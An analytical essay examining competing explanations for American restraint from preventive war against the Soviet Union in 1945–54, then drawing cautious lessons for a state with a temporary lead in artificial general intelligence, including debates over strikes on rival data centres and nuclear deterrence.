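Truman and Eisenhower both said why they would not attack the Soviet Union, but presidents do not always give their real reasons, and they sometimes have several when one would be enough. Historians and political scientists have offered five main explanations, and most scholars accept more than one. The explanations are still worth testing separately because they imply different things about what officials did and when.

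| Why the United States held back | What should be true if this is right | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| It lacked the means | Interest in attacking rises with the number of bombs, and officials who want a war try to build the force for one | Officials refuse even when they have the force, or never try to build it |
| A moral norm forbade it | Officials object on moral grounds in private, even when they think they could win | Presidents privately treat an attack as a matter of cost and timing |
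| Voters, Congress and allies would not have allowed it | Polls show opposition, and officials worry about consent | The public favours war, or presidents expect to start one without asking |
| Officials misjudged how long the lead would last | People who expect an early Soviet bomb are keener to attack | Officials still refuse once they know the timetable |
| Rearmament was a cheaper way to keep the advantage | Interest in attacking fades as military spending rises | Officials hold back in years when they are not rearming either |

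### How strong was the temptation?

In "War for Peace" (1990), the historians Russell Buhite and Christopher Hamel concluded that practical difficulties and moral objections had both held the United States back from preventive war. They surveyed the decade from 1945 to 1955 and found advocates of such a war both inside and outside the government. Many of these advocates argued in moral terms and compared an attack on the Soviet Union with stopping Germany and Japan before they could take the offensive.

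The political scientist Silverstone (2003), in *Can Democracies Initiate Preventive War?*, takes several episodes from a survey. During the Berlin blockade, Forrestal and General Vandenberg recommended that Truman consider carrying out the Broiler war plan, which could have caused up to seven million Soviet casualties. This is not a clear case of preventive war, because the Soviets had already started a crisis that might have led to fighting.

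Silverstone, citing another historian, describes a proposal from late 1945 in which the Joint Chiefs' intelligence committee recommended an atomic strike if Soviet industry and science seemed to be giving the country a capacity for "eventual attack against the United States or defense against our attack". The ability to shoot down American bombers could therefore have been enough to meet the committee's condition, even if the Soviet Union had no means of attacking the United States.

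The political scientist Scott Sagan argued in the 1990s that proposals for preventive war tend to come from soldiers. In his view, officers are more likely than civilians to think war is inevitable. He argued that they also prefer to attack, because the attacker chooses the time and place, and that they are trained to think about victory more than about domestic politics or the world after the war. Sagan concluded that civilian control had kept the United States from acting on these proposals, and he worried about new nuclear states run by soldiers.

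Sagan's theory that officers are more inclined than civilians to favor preventive war fits the intelligence committee, General Anderson and a study group that worked for the Joint Chiefs in 1954. The group suggested that the United States consider provoking a war before Soviet hydrogen bombs became a serious threat, and Eisenhower rejected the idea. But General Matthew Ridgway, the Army's chief of staff, also condemned the proposal, and in 1950 General Omar Bradley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, had said publicly that the country would not wage preventive war. Russell, von Neumann, Burnham and Matthews, who spoke in favor of threatening or starting a war, were all civilians. Officers may well have been more inclined to attack than civilians were, but most people in both groups left no record of their views.

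### Lack of means, and the price of using them

The simplest explanation is that the United States was too weak to fight a preventive war. In April 1947 David Lilienthal, the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, told Truman that none of the country's bombs was ready for immediate use. When Forrestal and Vandenberg raised the Broiler war plan the next year, the country had, by Silverstone's count, only 32 B-29s to carry its bombs. Silverstone therefore thinks America's moral limits "were never truly put to the test" during the monopoly.

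*Historical Trends on Preemption*, almost certainly written by the political scientist George Quester, finds this explanation incomplete. The Defense Department released it with the author's name blacked out, but its chapter titles match those of Quester's *Preemption, prevention and proliferation* (2009). It asks why, if bombs were scarce, Truman did not put more money and people into making them, and why the West did not strengthen its weak armies. If the West let its armies shrink because it was relying on the American bomb, its leaders should have been all the more anxious to keep anyone else from getting one.

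The United States lacked the means for a preventive war partly because trouble with the reactors at Hanford, in Washington State, slowed plutonium production in 1946, and because voters wanted their soldiers home. But Truman spent those years pursuing international control of atomic energy and never ordered a crash programme to prepare for such a war. Lack of means explains quite well why he did not attack the Soviet Union in 1947, but not why he wasn't trying to acquire the means to do so by 1949.

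Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro, two political scientists who published their theory in the 2010s, look at the cost of war instead of counting weapons. They start from the fact that a country chooses whether to build a bomb, and that it chooses with an eye on what its rivals might do. Three things can happen:

- War would cost the rival more than it would lose by letting the country arm. A threat to attack is then hard to believe, so the country builds its bomb and the rival puts up with it.
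- War would cost the rival less than that, and the rival can see any bomb programme. The threat is then believable, so the country does not start one, and there is no war.
- War would cost the rival less than that, but the programme is hidden. The country may then try its luck, and the rival may attack on suspicion.

In a simplified version of Debs and Monteiro's model, L is what the United States would lose by letting the Soviet Union arm, C is what it would lose by attacking, and π is the chance that the Soviet Union is developing a bomb. An attack is worth considering only if π × L > C. Since π can't be more than 1, no intelligence report, however good, justifies an attack when C is larger than L. Debs and Monteiro think C was larger in the Soviet case, mainly because the Red Army could have overrun Western Europe.

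If they are right, the CIA's bad forecasts made no difference, because a perfect forecast would have led to the same decision. The forecasts mattered only if an attack would have done fairly little harm. In the invented figures used earlier, waiting did 30 units of harm if the Soviets got a bomb, and an attack certain to disarm them did 10, so a president would have needed to think a Soviet bomb at least one-third likely to justify attacking. If the attack had only a 50 percent chance of disarming them, even certainty about the Soviet bomb would not have justified it.

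The theory's weakness is that L is hard to estimate. Burnham thought an armed Soviet Union would destroy civilisation or rule it, so he would have put L above almost any cost. Debs and Monteiro can explain why officials who thought roughly as Kennan did showed restraint, but not why those officials were in charge instead of Burnham.

### A norm against starting wars

Quester thinks moral aversion was the most important reason for American restraint, because Americans did not see themselves as people who start wars. He accepts that the shortage of bombs, the weak armies, the bad forecasts and a false hope of monopolizing the world's uranium each played a part, but he finds each of them insufficient. This argument by elimination is risky, because the four factors together may have been sufficient.

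What people said is better evidence for the norm. Henry Stimson, who had been Secretary of War when the United States dropped atomic bombs on Japan, called preventive war "worse than nonsense" and thought Americans would be "tragically miscast" as conquerors. George Marshall, as Secretary of Defense, argued that the moral advantage of not attacking outweighed any military gain. Dulles wrote that no man should "arrogate to himself the power to decide" that mankind would benefit from killing tens of millions of people.

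Quester argues that the norm was against starting a war, and that the destruction of Hiroshima and Nagasaki was consistent with it because Americans believed Japan had brought the war on itself at Pearl Harbor. The polls mentioned earlier support him, since far more Americans were willing to use the bomb first in a war than to begin one.

Silverstone is more doubtful, at least in 2003. He finds moral objections throughout the debate, but also moral arguments for attacking. Burnham held that a sudden blow was "morally obligatory" if it would save lives and shorten an unavoidable war. Silverstone also thinks Eisenhower rejected preventive war for practical reasons only: the Soviets could retaliate, nobody knew what to do with the world after such a victory, and Congress could not secretly meet to vote for a surprise attack.

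This goes a little too far, because Eisenhower told reporters in August 1954 that he had moral reasons as well, and worrying about what to do with a ruined world is partly a moral concern. But his private record counts against a simple version of the norm, since he is unlikely to have kept returning to the idea if he had thought it morally out of bounds. He had asked Dulles whether duty might require the United States to start a war. A few months later, Churchill suggested to him that the West might need to act before the Soviets caught up in atomic bombs, and by Churchill's account Eisenhower replied that "it ought to be considered." At a National Security Council meeting on 24 June 1954, Eisenhower asked whether the country should now get ready to fight the Soviet Union, and said he had never raised the question facetiously.

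Silverstone's later view seems firmer. The publisher's description of his 2007 book, *Preventive War and American Democracy*, credits the norm with "a decisive restraining effect" in the early Cold War. It is hard to argue that the effect was decisive for Eisenhower. It may have been for Truman, although all his clear statements on the subject date from 1950 or later, when he also had strong practical reasons not to attack.

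### Voters, Congress and allies

Even a president without scruples might have thought a preventive war politically impossible. Several prominent writers of the time said it was. Hans Morgenthau, a leading theorist of international politics, called preventive war "abhorrent to democratic public opinion", and Henry Kissinger wrote in 1955 that there was "an air of unreality" about it. Silverstone collects the relevant Gallup polls.

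| Date of poll | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| April 1946 | "Should the United States continue to manufacture the atom bomb?" | Yes 61%, no 30% |
| August–September 1947 | Which of four attitudes to Russia is best? | Be friendly, even with many concessions 6%; be friendly, without too many concessions 50%; make no special effort 18%; have as little as possible to do with Russia 21% |
| January–February 1950 | Should the United States try to make a far more powerful bomb? | Yes 73%, no 18% |
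| February 1950 | Should it seek an agreement with Russia to control atomic and hydrogen bombs? | Yes 68%, no 23% |
| July 1950 | "Do you think the United States should declare war on Russia now?" | Yes 15%, no 79% |
| November 1951 | Should Truman and Churchill meet Stalin to try to settle differences? | Yes 70%, no 21% |
| August 1954 | Should "we" go to war against Russia now, while ahead in atomic and hydrogen bombs? | Agree 13%, disagree 76% |
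| October 1954 | Can the West live more or less peacefully with the Russians, or is there "bound to be a major war sooner or later"? | Live peacefully 23%, major war 64% |

The remaining respondents had no opinion. From May 1946, Gallup also asked repeatedly whether Russia was trying to become "the ruling power of the world" or only protecting itself against attack. Most people chose world domination from the start, and the majority grew over the next several years.

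These polls strongly support the democratic explanation for 1950 and 1954. About three quarters or more of Americans opposed starting a war, even during the Korean War and when the pollster reminded them of their country's lead in weapons. There is much less evidence for the monopoly years, because none of the polls Silverstone reports for 1946 to 1949 included a question about attacking the Soviet Union.

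Silverstone infers that Americans never gave up hope that war could be avoided, but the last poll in the table suggests otherwise. If 64 percent thought a major war was bound to come and only 13 percent wanted to fight it now, then at least half the country expected a war but did not favour starting it. This comparison is rough because the two polls were about seven weeks apart. Most people who shared von Neumann's belief that war was coming evidently did not share his wish to start it at once. Gallup did not ask them why, but perhaps they thought that starting it was wrong, dreaded what the war would bring, or thought "sooner or later" might mean much later.

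Public opposition also does not prove that voters could have stopped a president. Truman fought in Korea without asking Congress to declare war, and Nitze's team expected most Americans to rally behind a war once it began. The political scientist Randall Schweller claimed in 1992 that no democratic great power had ever started a preventive war. Ten years later, 77 percent of the Senate and 69 percent of the House voted to let President George W. Bush use force against Iraq, in what Silverstone considers a preventive war. Democracy makes such a war harder to start, especially by surprise, but not impossible.

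The allies were a more direct obstacle, since for most of the period American bombers needed British airfields to reach their main targets. Quester adds that Truman would have needed an incident in which the Soviets appeared to strike first. The first open Communist invasion across a recognised line came in Korea in June 1950, when the Soviets already had the bomb.

### Trachtenberg's wasting asset

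The historian Marc Trachtenberg did the most to show that American leaders took the coming loss of their atomic advantage seriously. In "A Wasting Asset" (1988–89), he wrote that American atomic superiority was still valuable in 1949 but would lose its value as the Soviet arsenal grew. He argued that fear of this shift strongly influenced American policy for the next five years, making it cautious at first and bolder later.

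In *Making Grand Strategy*, Trachtenberg (1999) points out that NSC 68 called for a "policy of calculated and gradual coercion", though historians usually treat it as a statement of containment, a defensive policy. Nitze's team, which drafted it, wanted a force so large that the Soviets would have to retreat without a shot being fired. Acheson, whom Bradley later called an "uncompromising hawk", held much the same view.

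In 1950 that force did not exist, and officials knew it. When Chinese armies drove the United Nations forces south that winter, Truman's government would not bomb the bases in Manchuria or blockade the Chinese coast. Trachtenberg attributes much of this caution to American weakness. A wider war might have brought in the Soviet Union when the United States could lose Western Europe and was not sure of winning the rest of the war. In this view, the sensible course was to avoid a showdown, rearm quickly and face Moscow later from a stronger position.

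American leaders became more willing to take risks as their forces grew. In May 1953 Eisenhower's government agreed in principle to extend the war to China and use atomic weapons if the armistice talks in Korea failed. Two years earlier Truman's government had considered attacks on China far too dangerous.

Trachtenberg argues that it took two years to transform the military balance, and by then Truman's administration was about to leave office. Its successor cut military spending, and Dulles opposed an aggressive policy. In January 1953 Nitze was already complaining that the country was becoming "a sort of hedge-hog", unattractive to attack but not much of a worry to anyone at a distance. By the end of 1954 the government had settled for an essentially defensive strategy, and preventive war faded as a serious option.

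This account explains the change in American behaviour between 1951 and 1953 better than any other. It also suggests that restraint was partly accidental, because the officials who most wanted to use the new strength lost their jobs just as the United States acquired it. But Acheson and Nitze wanted to pressure the Soviets into retreating, and little evidence suggests they would have started a war if the Soviets had refused. Being willing to bomb China during an existing war is also very different from being willing to start one by attacking the Soviet Union.

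Betts, a political scientist, notes in Jervis, Betts and colleagues (2012), in *Roundtable, Volume IV, No. 1*, that research convinced Trachtenberg he had underestimated how common preventive-war thinking was. Betts admires the work but finds Trachtenberg a bit too sympathetic to the logic of preventive war and not clear enough about its drawbacks. Jervis doubts that leaders are as consistent as Trachtenberg portrays them. They often improvise and follow contradictory policies, so a cautious decision in 1951 and a bold one in 1953 need not belong to a single plan.

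Trachtenberg's evidence also bears on whether the United States rearmed instead of going to war. American defence spending rose from 6.9 percent of gross national product in fiscal 1951 to 13.8 percent in fiscal 1953, according to *NSC 68 and the Soviet threat* (2009). That was a heavy burden, though at its peak the Second World War had taken more than a third of national output. Eisenhower raised the question of starting a war just when he had decided that the burden was too heavy to carry indefinitely, as one would expect if he saw war and rearmament as alternatives.

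### Why not 1948, and why not 1953?

In 1948 the Soviet Union could not have retaliated with atomic bombs against an American attack. Lack of means explains most of the restraint that year, since the whole American arsenal might have destroyed about six targets. Rearmament does not explain it, because Truman was holding down the defence budget. A norm against preventive war and the likely opposition of voters are both consistent with the restraint, and Truman faced an election that November, but neither was really tested because an attack had so little chance of working.

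Officials overestimated how long the Soviet Union would take to build a bomb, which helps to explain why they were in no hurry to acquire the means for a preventive attack. McGeorge Bundy, whom Silverstone quotes, wrote that Truman believed the United States could stay "decisively superior for years". But people's forecasts were a poor guide to their views on attacking. Groves, who thought the lead would last longest, wrote one of the earliest proposals for destroying a rival's bomb plants, while Bethe and Seitz, who expected a Soviet bomb much sooner, did not call for war. Quester also doubts that expecting a Soviet bomb in ten years instead of five would justify giving preventive war so little thought.

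By 1953 the American stockpile was so large that a lack of means no longer explains American restraint. Nor does a mistaken timetable for the growth of Soviet strength, because officials had spent three years studying forecasts of it. The damage a war would do still explains restraint, since the Soviet Union now had atomic bombs as well as the Red Army. Public opposition also remained as strong as ever, judging by the poll of August 1954. Rearmament partly explains restraint too, because it had just given the United States a large lead that the country could keep for a few more years without a war.

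American restraint in 1950 and 1951 may be the hardest to explain. On atomic strength alone, that was the best time to attack, but to many people at the time it looked like the worst. In 1950 Time's *Background For War* called a preventive war that year "military nonsense", because the Soviets would take Western Europe and might rebuild their power there. It said the United States would have a better chance in 1953, despite a smaller atomic lead, if 60 good divisions were defending Europe by then.

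American atomic superiority was shrinking while Western armies were growing, so waiting for stronger armies meant losing some of the atomic advantage. In 1953, NATO still had far fewer than 60 divisions ready to fight, and the Soviets had enough bombs to wreck some of the cities those divisions were supposed to protect. The leaders who would have had to order an attack never expected light losses in any of these years.

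The expected harm from a war is therefore the only one of these reasons that explains American restraint throughout the period, although in 1948 that harm was a long land war and by 1953 it included atomic retaliation. It doesn't explain why the government did so little during the monopoly to reduce that harm. The mistaken timetable and the dislike of starting wars are both plausible explanations, and it is very hard to say which mattered more.

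### What the archives cannot settle

The reasons all weighed against an attack, so it is hard to tell whether the norm could have stopped Truman by itself. To find out, a historian would need a moment when he believed that an attack would succeed easily and that the public would accept it, and no such moment occurred. Eisenhower's story about the monk who gave only the first of his seven reasons illustrates the problem, since historians would like to know whether any of the other six would have kept him from leaving.

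The documentary record is also incomplete. Gentile notes that officials who favoured preventive war were often cryptic about it because it offended a strong American ideal, so the absence of a written proposal does not show that nobody considered it. The same ideal gave opponents a reason to put their objections in moral terms even if their real worry was the Red Army. Truman did not publicly address preventive war before 1950, and his silence during the monopoly could reflect disgust, indifference or a belief that he had plenty of time.

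In *Rethinking the Bomb*, the historian Francis Gavin separates four strands of American nuclear history: what strategists thought, what officials said in public, what the military planned to do, and what presidents believed. These often differ. Anderson's lectures, Truman's broadcast, the Offtackle plan and Eisenhower's memorandum belong to different strands, and historians who rely mainly on different strands will reach different answers about how close the country came to war. Gavin adds that nuclear weapons raise such serious moral questions that it is hard to separate scholarship from advocacy. Dülffer and Schuker, two of the reviewers in Jervis and colleagues, doubt that enough documents are available yet to support many of Trachtenberg's conclusions.

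Even complete archives would not show what Stalin would have done if American bombers had attacked, or whether the Soviet state would have held together. Nor would they show whether restraint was wise, because that depends partly on future events. Quester points out that if nuclear deterrence lasts a hundred years, people will regard a preventive war in the 1940s as an unnecessary crime. If deterrence fails and cities are destroyed, he thinks the case Russell made in 1945 will look much stronger.

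## What the episode suggests about a temporary lead in AGI

The first country to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive work, may face a choice like Truman's. If it expected its lead to be temporary, it might consider attacking its main rival, or threatening to, before the rival caught up. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) reports that many people now expect AGI within a decade and that a few think it has already arrived. Most writers on the subject have the United States and China in mind.

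### Who would attack whom

During the atomic monopoly, Americans debated whether to attack the Soviet Union before it had the bomb. Much of the writing on AI and war considers the reverse case, in which the states that are behind attack the leader. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued that if one state tried to gain a monopoly on the most advanced AI, its rivals would sabotage or attack its projects. They called this "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction" and hoped the threat of it would deter every state from trying. The equivalent in the 1940s would have been a Soviet raid on Los Alamos before the first atomic test.

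But the leading state could have its own reasons to attack. Karl Mueller notes in a chapter of Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) that a preventive attack could appeal to a state that already had AGI and was determined to keep its advantage. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) think a war over AGI is unlikely, but they find that a state would be more likely to fight to preserve a monopoly than to prevent one. If they are right, a state with a monopoly to protect, as the United States had under Truman, poses the greater risk of war.

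Jacob Stokes considered a case between these two in *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), which he wrote for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. In his scenario, China is behind but makes a surprise breakthrough and comes close to AGI first. The South China Morning Post reported in September that he wanted the US government to weigh diplomacy, espionage, cyberattacks and even military strikes on Chinese data centres, possibly before China had AGI. The United States would then be a leader about to be overtaken, which it never was in the 1940s.

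Stokes was asking officials to study the options, so the title of the OECD's AI incident monitor entry, *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers* (2026), is misleading. Readers of 1940s war plans have made the same mistake, taking preparation for a war as a proposal to start one.

### The two leads compared

| | Atomic monopoly | Lead in AGI |
|---|---|---|
| What the leader has | A few bombs, and later hundreds | Software that might produce better weapons, faster growth or stronger cyberattacks |
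| How long the lead lasts | Four years, plus about four more of great superiority | Months, going by the models of 2026 |
| What the leader can see of the rival | Very little | Data centres and released models, but not secret work |
| How the rival can retaliate | With the Red Army, and from 1949 a few bombs | With nuclear weapons |
| What survives an attack | Science, industry and most of the bomb programme | Researchers, methods and probably copies of the software |

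In 1948 the bomb was both the reason for attacking the Soviet Union and the main means of doing it. A lead in AGI would give a country a reason to attack, but would add much to its military strength only after people had turned the AI's ideas into weapons. If the United States struck Chinese data centres tomorrow, it would rely mostly on missiles, bombers and cyberweapons it already has.

Turning a lead in AGI into military power could take years. CNAS argues that AGI would not automatically bring dominance, because it would have to do valuable tasks at a lower cost than the alternatives. In the Perry World House volume, the political scientist James Fearon adds that even a brilliant design for a drone swarm needs factories, production lines and an army that knows how to use it. The early history of the bomb supports both arguments. The United States knew how to build atomic bombs in 1945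 but had only nine a year later. Cyberattacks may be an exception, since software needs no factory.

### Months instead of years

By September 2026 the American lead in the most advanced AI models was a matter of months, according to the research group Epoch AI. The Cipher Brief, a national security publication, reports that the gap has shrunk from the year or more that people once assumed. These comparisons rely mainly on released models, so the real gap could be larger or smaller.

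A rival can also erase an AI lead by theft more easily than Stalin could erase the atomic one. His spies got him a bomb design, but he still needed uranium, reactors and plants in the Urals. Someone who steals the weights of an AI model, the numbers that determine how it behaves, has the finished product and needs only computers to run it. Katzke and Futerman (2025) warn in *The Manhattan Trap* that capable states may be able to steal weights despite strict security.

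Political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who also contributed to the Perry World House volume, expect no substantial gap between the major powers' milestones. They think even a temporary lead would leave its holder unsure how large it was or how long it would last, and therefore less inclined to take dramatic action. Truman's government was also unsure about its lead, which may have helped keep it from acting. But uncertainty can also make officials more likely to act if they assume the worst.

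A lead of a few months could also matter much more than it sounds. Rendall and colleagues discuss an "intelligence explosion", in which AI improves AI faster and faster, and quote a forecast of a century's technological progress in a decade. At ten times the normal rate, a leader six months ahead would have technology five years more advanced than its rival's, a gap longer than the entire atomic monopoly. A rival progressing at the same pace would still reach the leader's current level in six months. Whether the leader could use its advantage in that time depends on how quickly it can build things.

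The leader would have some evidence about its rival that the CIA lacked. American researchers can test a Chinese model once it is released, whereas nobody in Washington ever examined a Soviet bomb. In another Perry World House chapter, Miles Brundage points out that advanced AI depends on large, visible stocks of computer chips. But he warns that it is hard to verify how the chips are used, and that better methods can get more out of the same number of chips. The CIA had a similar problem with the calcium from Bitterfeld.

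### A rival that already has nuclear weapons

The largest difference between the two cases is that China has nuclear weapons that can destroy American cities. When Truman had a monopoly, the Soviet Union could answer an attack by overrunning Western Europe, but it could not destroy an American city. An American president with a lead in AGI would therefore start in roughly the position Eisenhower was in during the later 1950s.

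The invented numbers used earlier show how much this matters. In that example an attack did 10 units of harm, and it was worth up to 30 if it was certain to disarm the rival. Now let r be the chance that China retaliates with nuclear weapons, and suppose that this does another 100 units of harm. Attacking then costs

10 + 100r

which reaches 30 when r is 20 percent. With a one-in-five chance of nuclear retaliation, even an attack that was sure to end the Chinese programme would be no better than waiting. If the attack had only an 80 percent chance of ending it, the acceptable harm would fall to 20, and a one-in-ten chance of retaliation would be enough to cancel the benefit.

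China might not respond with nuclear weapons to strikes on its data centres if the strikes were few and killed hardly anyone. Mueller thinks an attack below some threshold would carry little or no risk of a nuclear response, but that neither side could be certain where the threshold lay. The attacker would also have to consider how China might retaliate without nuclear weapons. Fearon notes that American forces in the western Pacific are already vulnerable to Chinese missiles.

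Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either country going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless. They add that leaders might still risk war, as Kennedy did in the Cuban missile crisis, if the other side would otherwise gain a decisive strategic advantage. By this they mean roughly what Burnham feared, a lead large enough to let one side impose its will on everyone else.

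### How much time an attack would buy

In 1949 American planners did not know where most of the Soviet atomic programme was. An attacker today would find large data centres much more easily. Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in March 2026, though neither host country has nuclear weapons.

Finding the buildings is only part of the problem. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, a co-author of an earlier RAND reply to Hendrycks and his colleagues doubts that the United States or China could hit hundreds of AI targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons, and sees no obvious point in a rival's progress at which to attack. A secret national project might offer fewer targets. As Katzke and Futerman observe, centralising a project to keep spies out makes it easier to destroy in a single attack, provided the attacker can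 find it.

An attack on a rival's AGI project would probably delay the rival but not secure a permanent monopoly, because the researchers and their methods would mostly survive, as Burnham said of the science behind the bomb. This was a strong objection to attacking the Soviet Union. It is weaker for AGI, because a leader might need only a short delay if it could use the time to make its lead permanent.

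Suppose the leader has a lead of L months, an attack delays the rival by D months, and the leader needs T months alone with AGI to gain a decisive strategic advantage. The attack is useful only if

L < T ≤ L + D

If L is longer than T, the leader has no need to attack. If T is longer than L + D, the rival catches up despite the attack and has a good reason to want revenge. With a lead of 6 months and a T of 24 months, for example, an attack would have to set China back by at least 18 months. Nobody knows T, and it may be infinite. The United States had the bomb to itself for 49 months and never gained that kind of advantage.

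### Could AGI disable a nuclear deterrent?

Fearon thinks that a country with AGI would still be vulnerable to nuclear retaliation. In his view, nuclear weapons were revolutionary because they let a country destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. That is why North Korea, with a tiny economy, is fairly safe from invasion, and why the United States has been unable to make it give up its weapons. AGI would change this only if it made possible a first strike that destroyed practically all of a rival's weapons, or a nearly perfect defence.

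A first strike would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden warheads at about the same time. Thousands of things would have to go right, and nobody could rehearse the whole operation. Suppose the rival has 300 weapons and each has a 99 percent chance of being destroyed, independently of the others. The chance of destroying them all is 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 5 percent. Raising that to 90 percent would require about a 99.96 percent chance of destroying each weapon. The rival could also add decoys.

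Cyberattacks might disable a rival's weapons instead, but Fearon expects the effect would usually be temporary, so the attacker would have to follow up with bombs or overthrow the government. The rival could also disconnect its systems more thoroughly from outside networks. A perfect defence would have to stop missiles that change course at random and small bombs smuggled into the attacker's cities. Fearon doubts that a country that can't keep out drugs could keep out warheads.

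Others are less confident. Rendall and colleagues cite several writers, including Hendrycks and his co-authors and the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worry that advanced AI could locate submarines and mobile launchers or build a leak-proof missile shield. They say that people trying to judge what a superintelligence could do to a nuclear deterrent might be like gorillas wondering how humans could defeat them. Fearon replies to this kind of argument that nobody can sensibly discuss policy if AGI may have any power that physics allows. His complaint about the debate is fair, but, as Rendall and colleagues point out, a threat may be real even if it is hard to imagine.

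The calculation above also favours the defender by assuming that the weapons fail independently. An AI that found one flaw in the rival's command system might disable hundreds of weapons at once. Countermeasures also take time, and Fearon accepts that their speed would depend on politics and organisation. If AI progress became very fast, the leader might find a weakness before its rival had fixed it.

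Fearon's case is strong for AI that does roughly what the best human experts can do, only faster and in larger numbers, but much less certain for AI far beyond that. Even with such AI, a president would have to risk American cities on an untested plan, perhaps because an AI system had predicted it would work. The Air Force officers who planned to bomb the Soviet Union could at least practise on Dayton, where they learned that they would miss their targets.

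Belief in this ability could be dangerous even if the country leading in AGI lacked it. If Chinese leaders came to believe that their weapons were vulnerable, they might keep them ready to launch on shorter notice. Rendall and colleagues warn that even unjustified fears of a first strike could make states quicker to fire in a crisis.

### Four inferences from the atomic monopoly

America's restraint in 1945–53 is weak evidence that a country leading in AGI would also hold back. It comes from one country and two presidents, who had several good reasons not to attack. The most lasting of those reasons was the expected harm from a war. An American president facing China would expect even greater harm, so restraint from open war is likely while China's deterrent holds, though more because of China's missiles than any American habit of holding back.

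The leading country would also have an alternative to war, as Truman did when he rearmed. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) says that democracies have a "narrow window to pull ahead" and proposes that they use it to build computing power. It estimates that the biggest American technology companies will spend about $670 billion on data centres this year, or 2 percent of the country's output. The American defence budget took nearly 14 percent in fiscal 1953. A country that can afford 2 percent may not feel much pressure to fight instead, though companies are paying for the data centres and could stop.

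Some things make restraint less likely than in Truman's time. Truman had no covert way to destroy the Soviet atomic programme, and most of his bombers needed British airfields. An AGI leader could try to sabotage a rival's software without asking Congress or an ally, and Mueller thinks threats of retaliation do little to deter an attacker who expects to stay hidden. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes RAND exercises in which participants advised the American government on how to respond to AGI. Those who thought AGI gave a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing the government's normal procedures.

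One could also infer that an AGI lead will gain the United States little, because the atomic monopoly gained it little. Aschenbrenner hoped in 2024 that the United States could use a healthy lead to negotiate an international safety regime from a position of strength. This is close to what Russell wanted to do with the Baruch Plan. Stalin refused that plan before he had any atomic bombs, whereas China already has a nuclear arsenal. Fearon's argument about North Korea supports this inference. As long as China's nuclear deterrent holds, an AGI lead seems unlikely to force it to give up anything it considers vital.

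A lead in AGI might bring advantages that the atomic monopoly did not. An atomic bomb was good only for threatening or killing people, but AGI could make its owner rich and give other countries something they wanted. CNAS lists economic growth, influence over information and military power among the ways AGI could shift the balance between the two countries. In 1947 Kennan partly credited the prospect of American economic aid with stopping Soviet expansion. American wealth may therefore be a better guide than the bomb to what an AGI lead could achieve.

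The episode best supports the inference that a leader in AGI will misjudge how long its lead will last. American officials first thought they had plenty of time and then, in NSC 68, set themselves a deadline of 1954 based on weak calculations. An AGI leader could err in either direction, but underestimating the time left is more dangerous because it creates a reason to attack soon.

AGI also lacks a milestone as clear as the first Soviet test. CNAS warns that AGI's arrival might be neither sudden nor observable. In *The Race to What?*, a post about the AI race, the commentator Stefan Bauschard (2026) asks some of the right questions about a lead: on which capabilities, by how much, and for how long?

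Finally, the history might suggest that a rival will race harder when threatened. The American monopoly made Stalin hurry, but he would surely have wanted a bomb anyway. China may be less committed to a race for AGI. Rendall and colleagues see no clear sign that it is trying to beat the United States to superintelligence. CNAS finds that AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing but does not guide AI work in China as it does in Silicon Valley. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* describes Chinese developers as competing on other kinds of progress. If that is right, an American threat meant to win the race could help push China into it.

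Debs and Monteiro's theory allows for the opposite result, in which a believable threat to attack any visible programme persuades a country not to start one. But a threat to bomb a nuclear power is hard to believe, and AI has so many civilian uses that no large country is likely to give it up.

| Inference | If China's deterrent holds | If AGI could disable it |
|---|---|---|
| The leader will hold back | Likely for open war, less so for sabotage | Loses its main support |
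| The lead will buy little | Likely for coercion over vital interests | Doubtful, and false if the leader could win cheaply |
| The leader will misjudge its window | Likely | Likely, and more dangerous |
| The rival will race harder | Plausible | More likely, unless the rival attacks or gives way |

If AGI could disable China's deterrent, the country leading in AGI would be in a position like Truman's, but with thousands of nuclear weapons instead of nine. Restraint would then depend mostly on the norm against starting wars and on voters' opposition, neither of which was ever tested alone between 1945 and 1953. China would still have a large army and many ways to hurt its neighbours, so disabling its nuclear weapons would not by itself give the leading country a decisive strategic advantage.

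### What current writers advise

*Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, Burdette and Demelash's later version, still finds that war is unlikely. The newsletter Import AI quotes the four factors they consider most important: the expected shift in power, how well an attack would work, what the attacker would lose, and whether leaders think conflict is inevitable. An American who wanted to attack the Soviet Union in 1948 had to judge much the same things. Burdette and Demelash think the danger is greatest when leaders believe AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if those leaders also expect the country that gets it first to keep its lead.

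As Import AI notes, this is a problem for people who think AGI really will be that powerful, because convincing officials of it may make an attack more likely. Mueller advises the leader not to oversell AGI's military potential to an insecure rival, but he concedes that companies seeking investment have strong reasons to oversell it.

Besides military options, Stokes and CNAS recommend talks with China on AI, better tracking of its progress, and preparations to copy or steal Chinese AGI if China develops it first. William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight, told the South China Morning Post that strikes could start a war between two nuclear powers, and that bombing data centres for what they might do later would be "the height of recklessness". Gray's phrase "shooting on suspicion" brings the same objection to mind.

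Hartung is right to oppose strikes on Chinese data centres, at least while China can retaliate, but studying them could still be useful. The Harmon report supplied some of the best evidence against attacking the Soviet Union, and an honest study of these strikes might be just as discouraging. It would be wise not to publicise the study, though, given Kennan's complaint about maps of Soviet cities in American newspapers.

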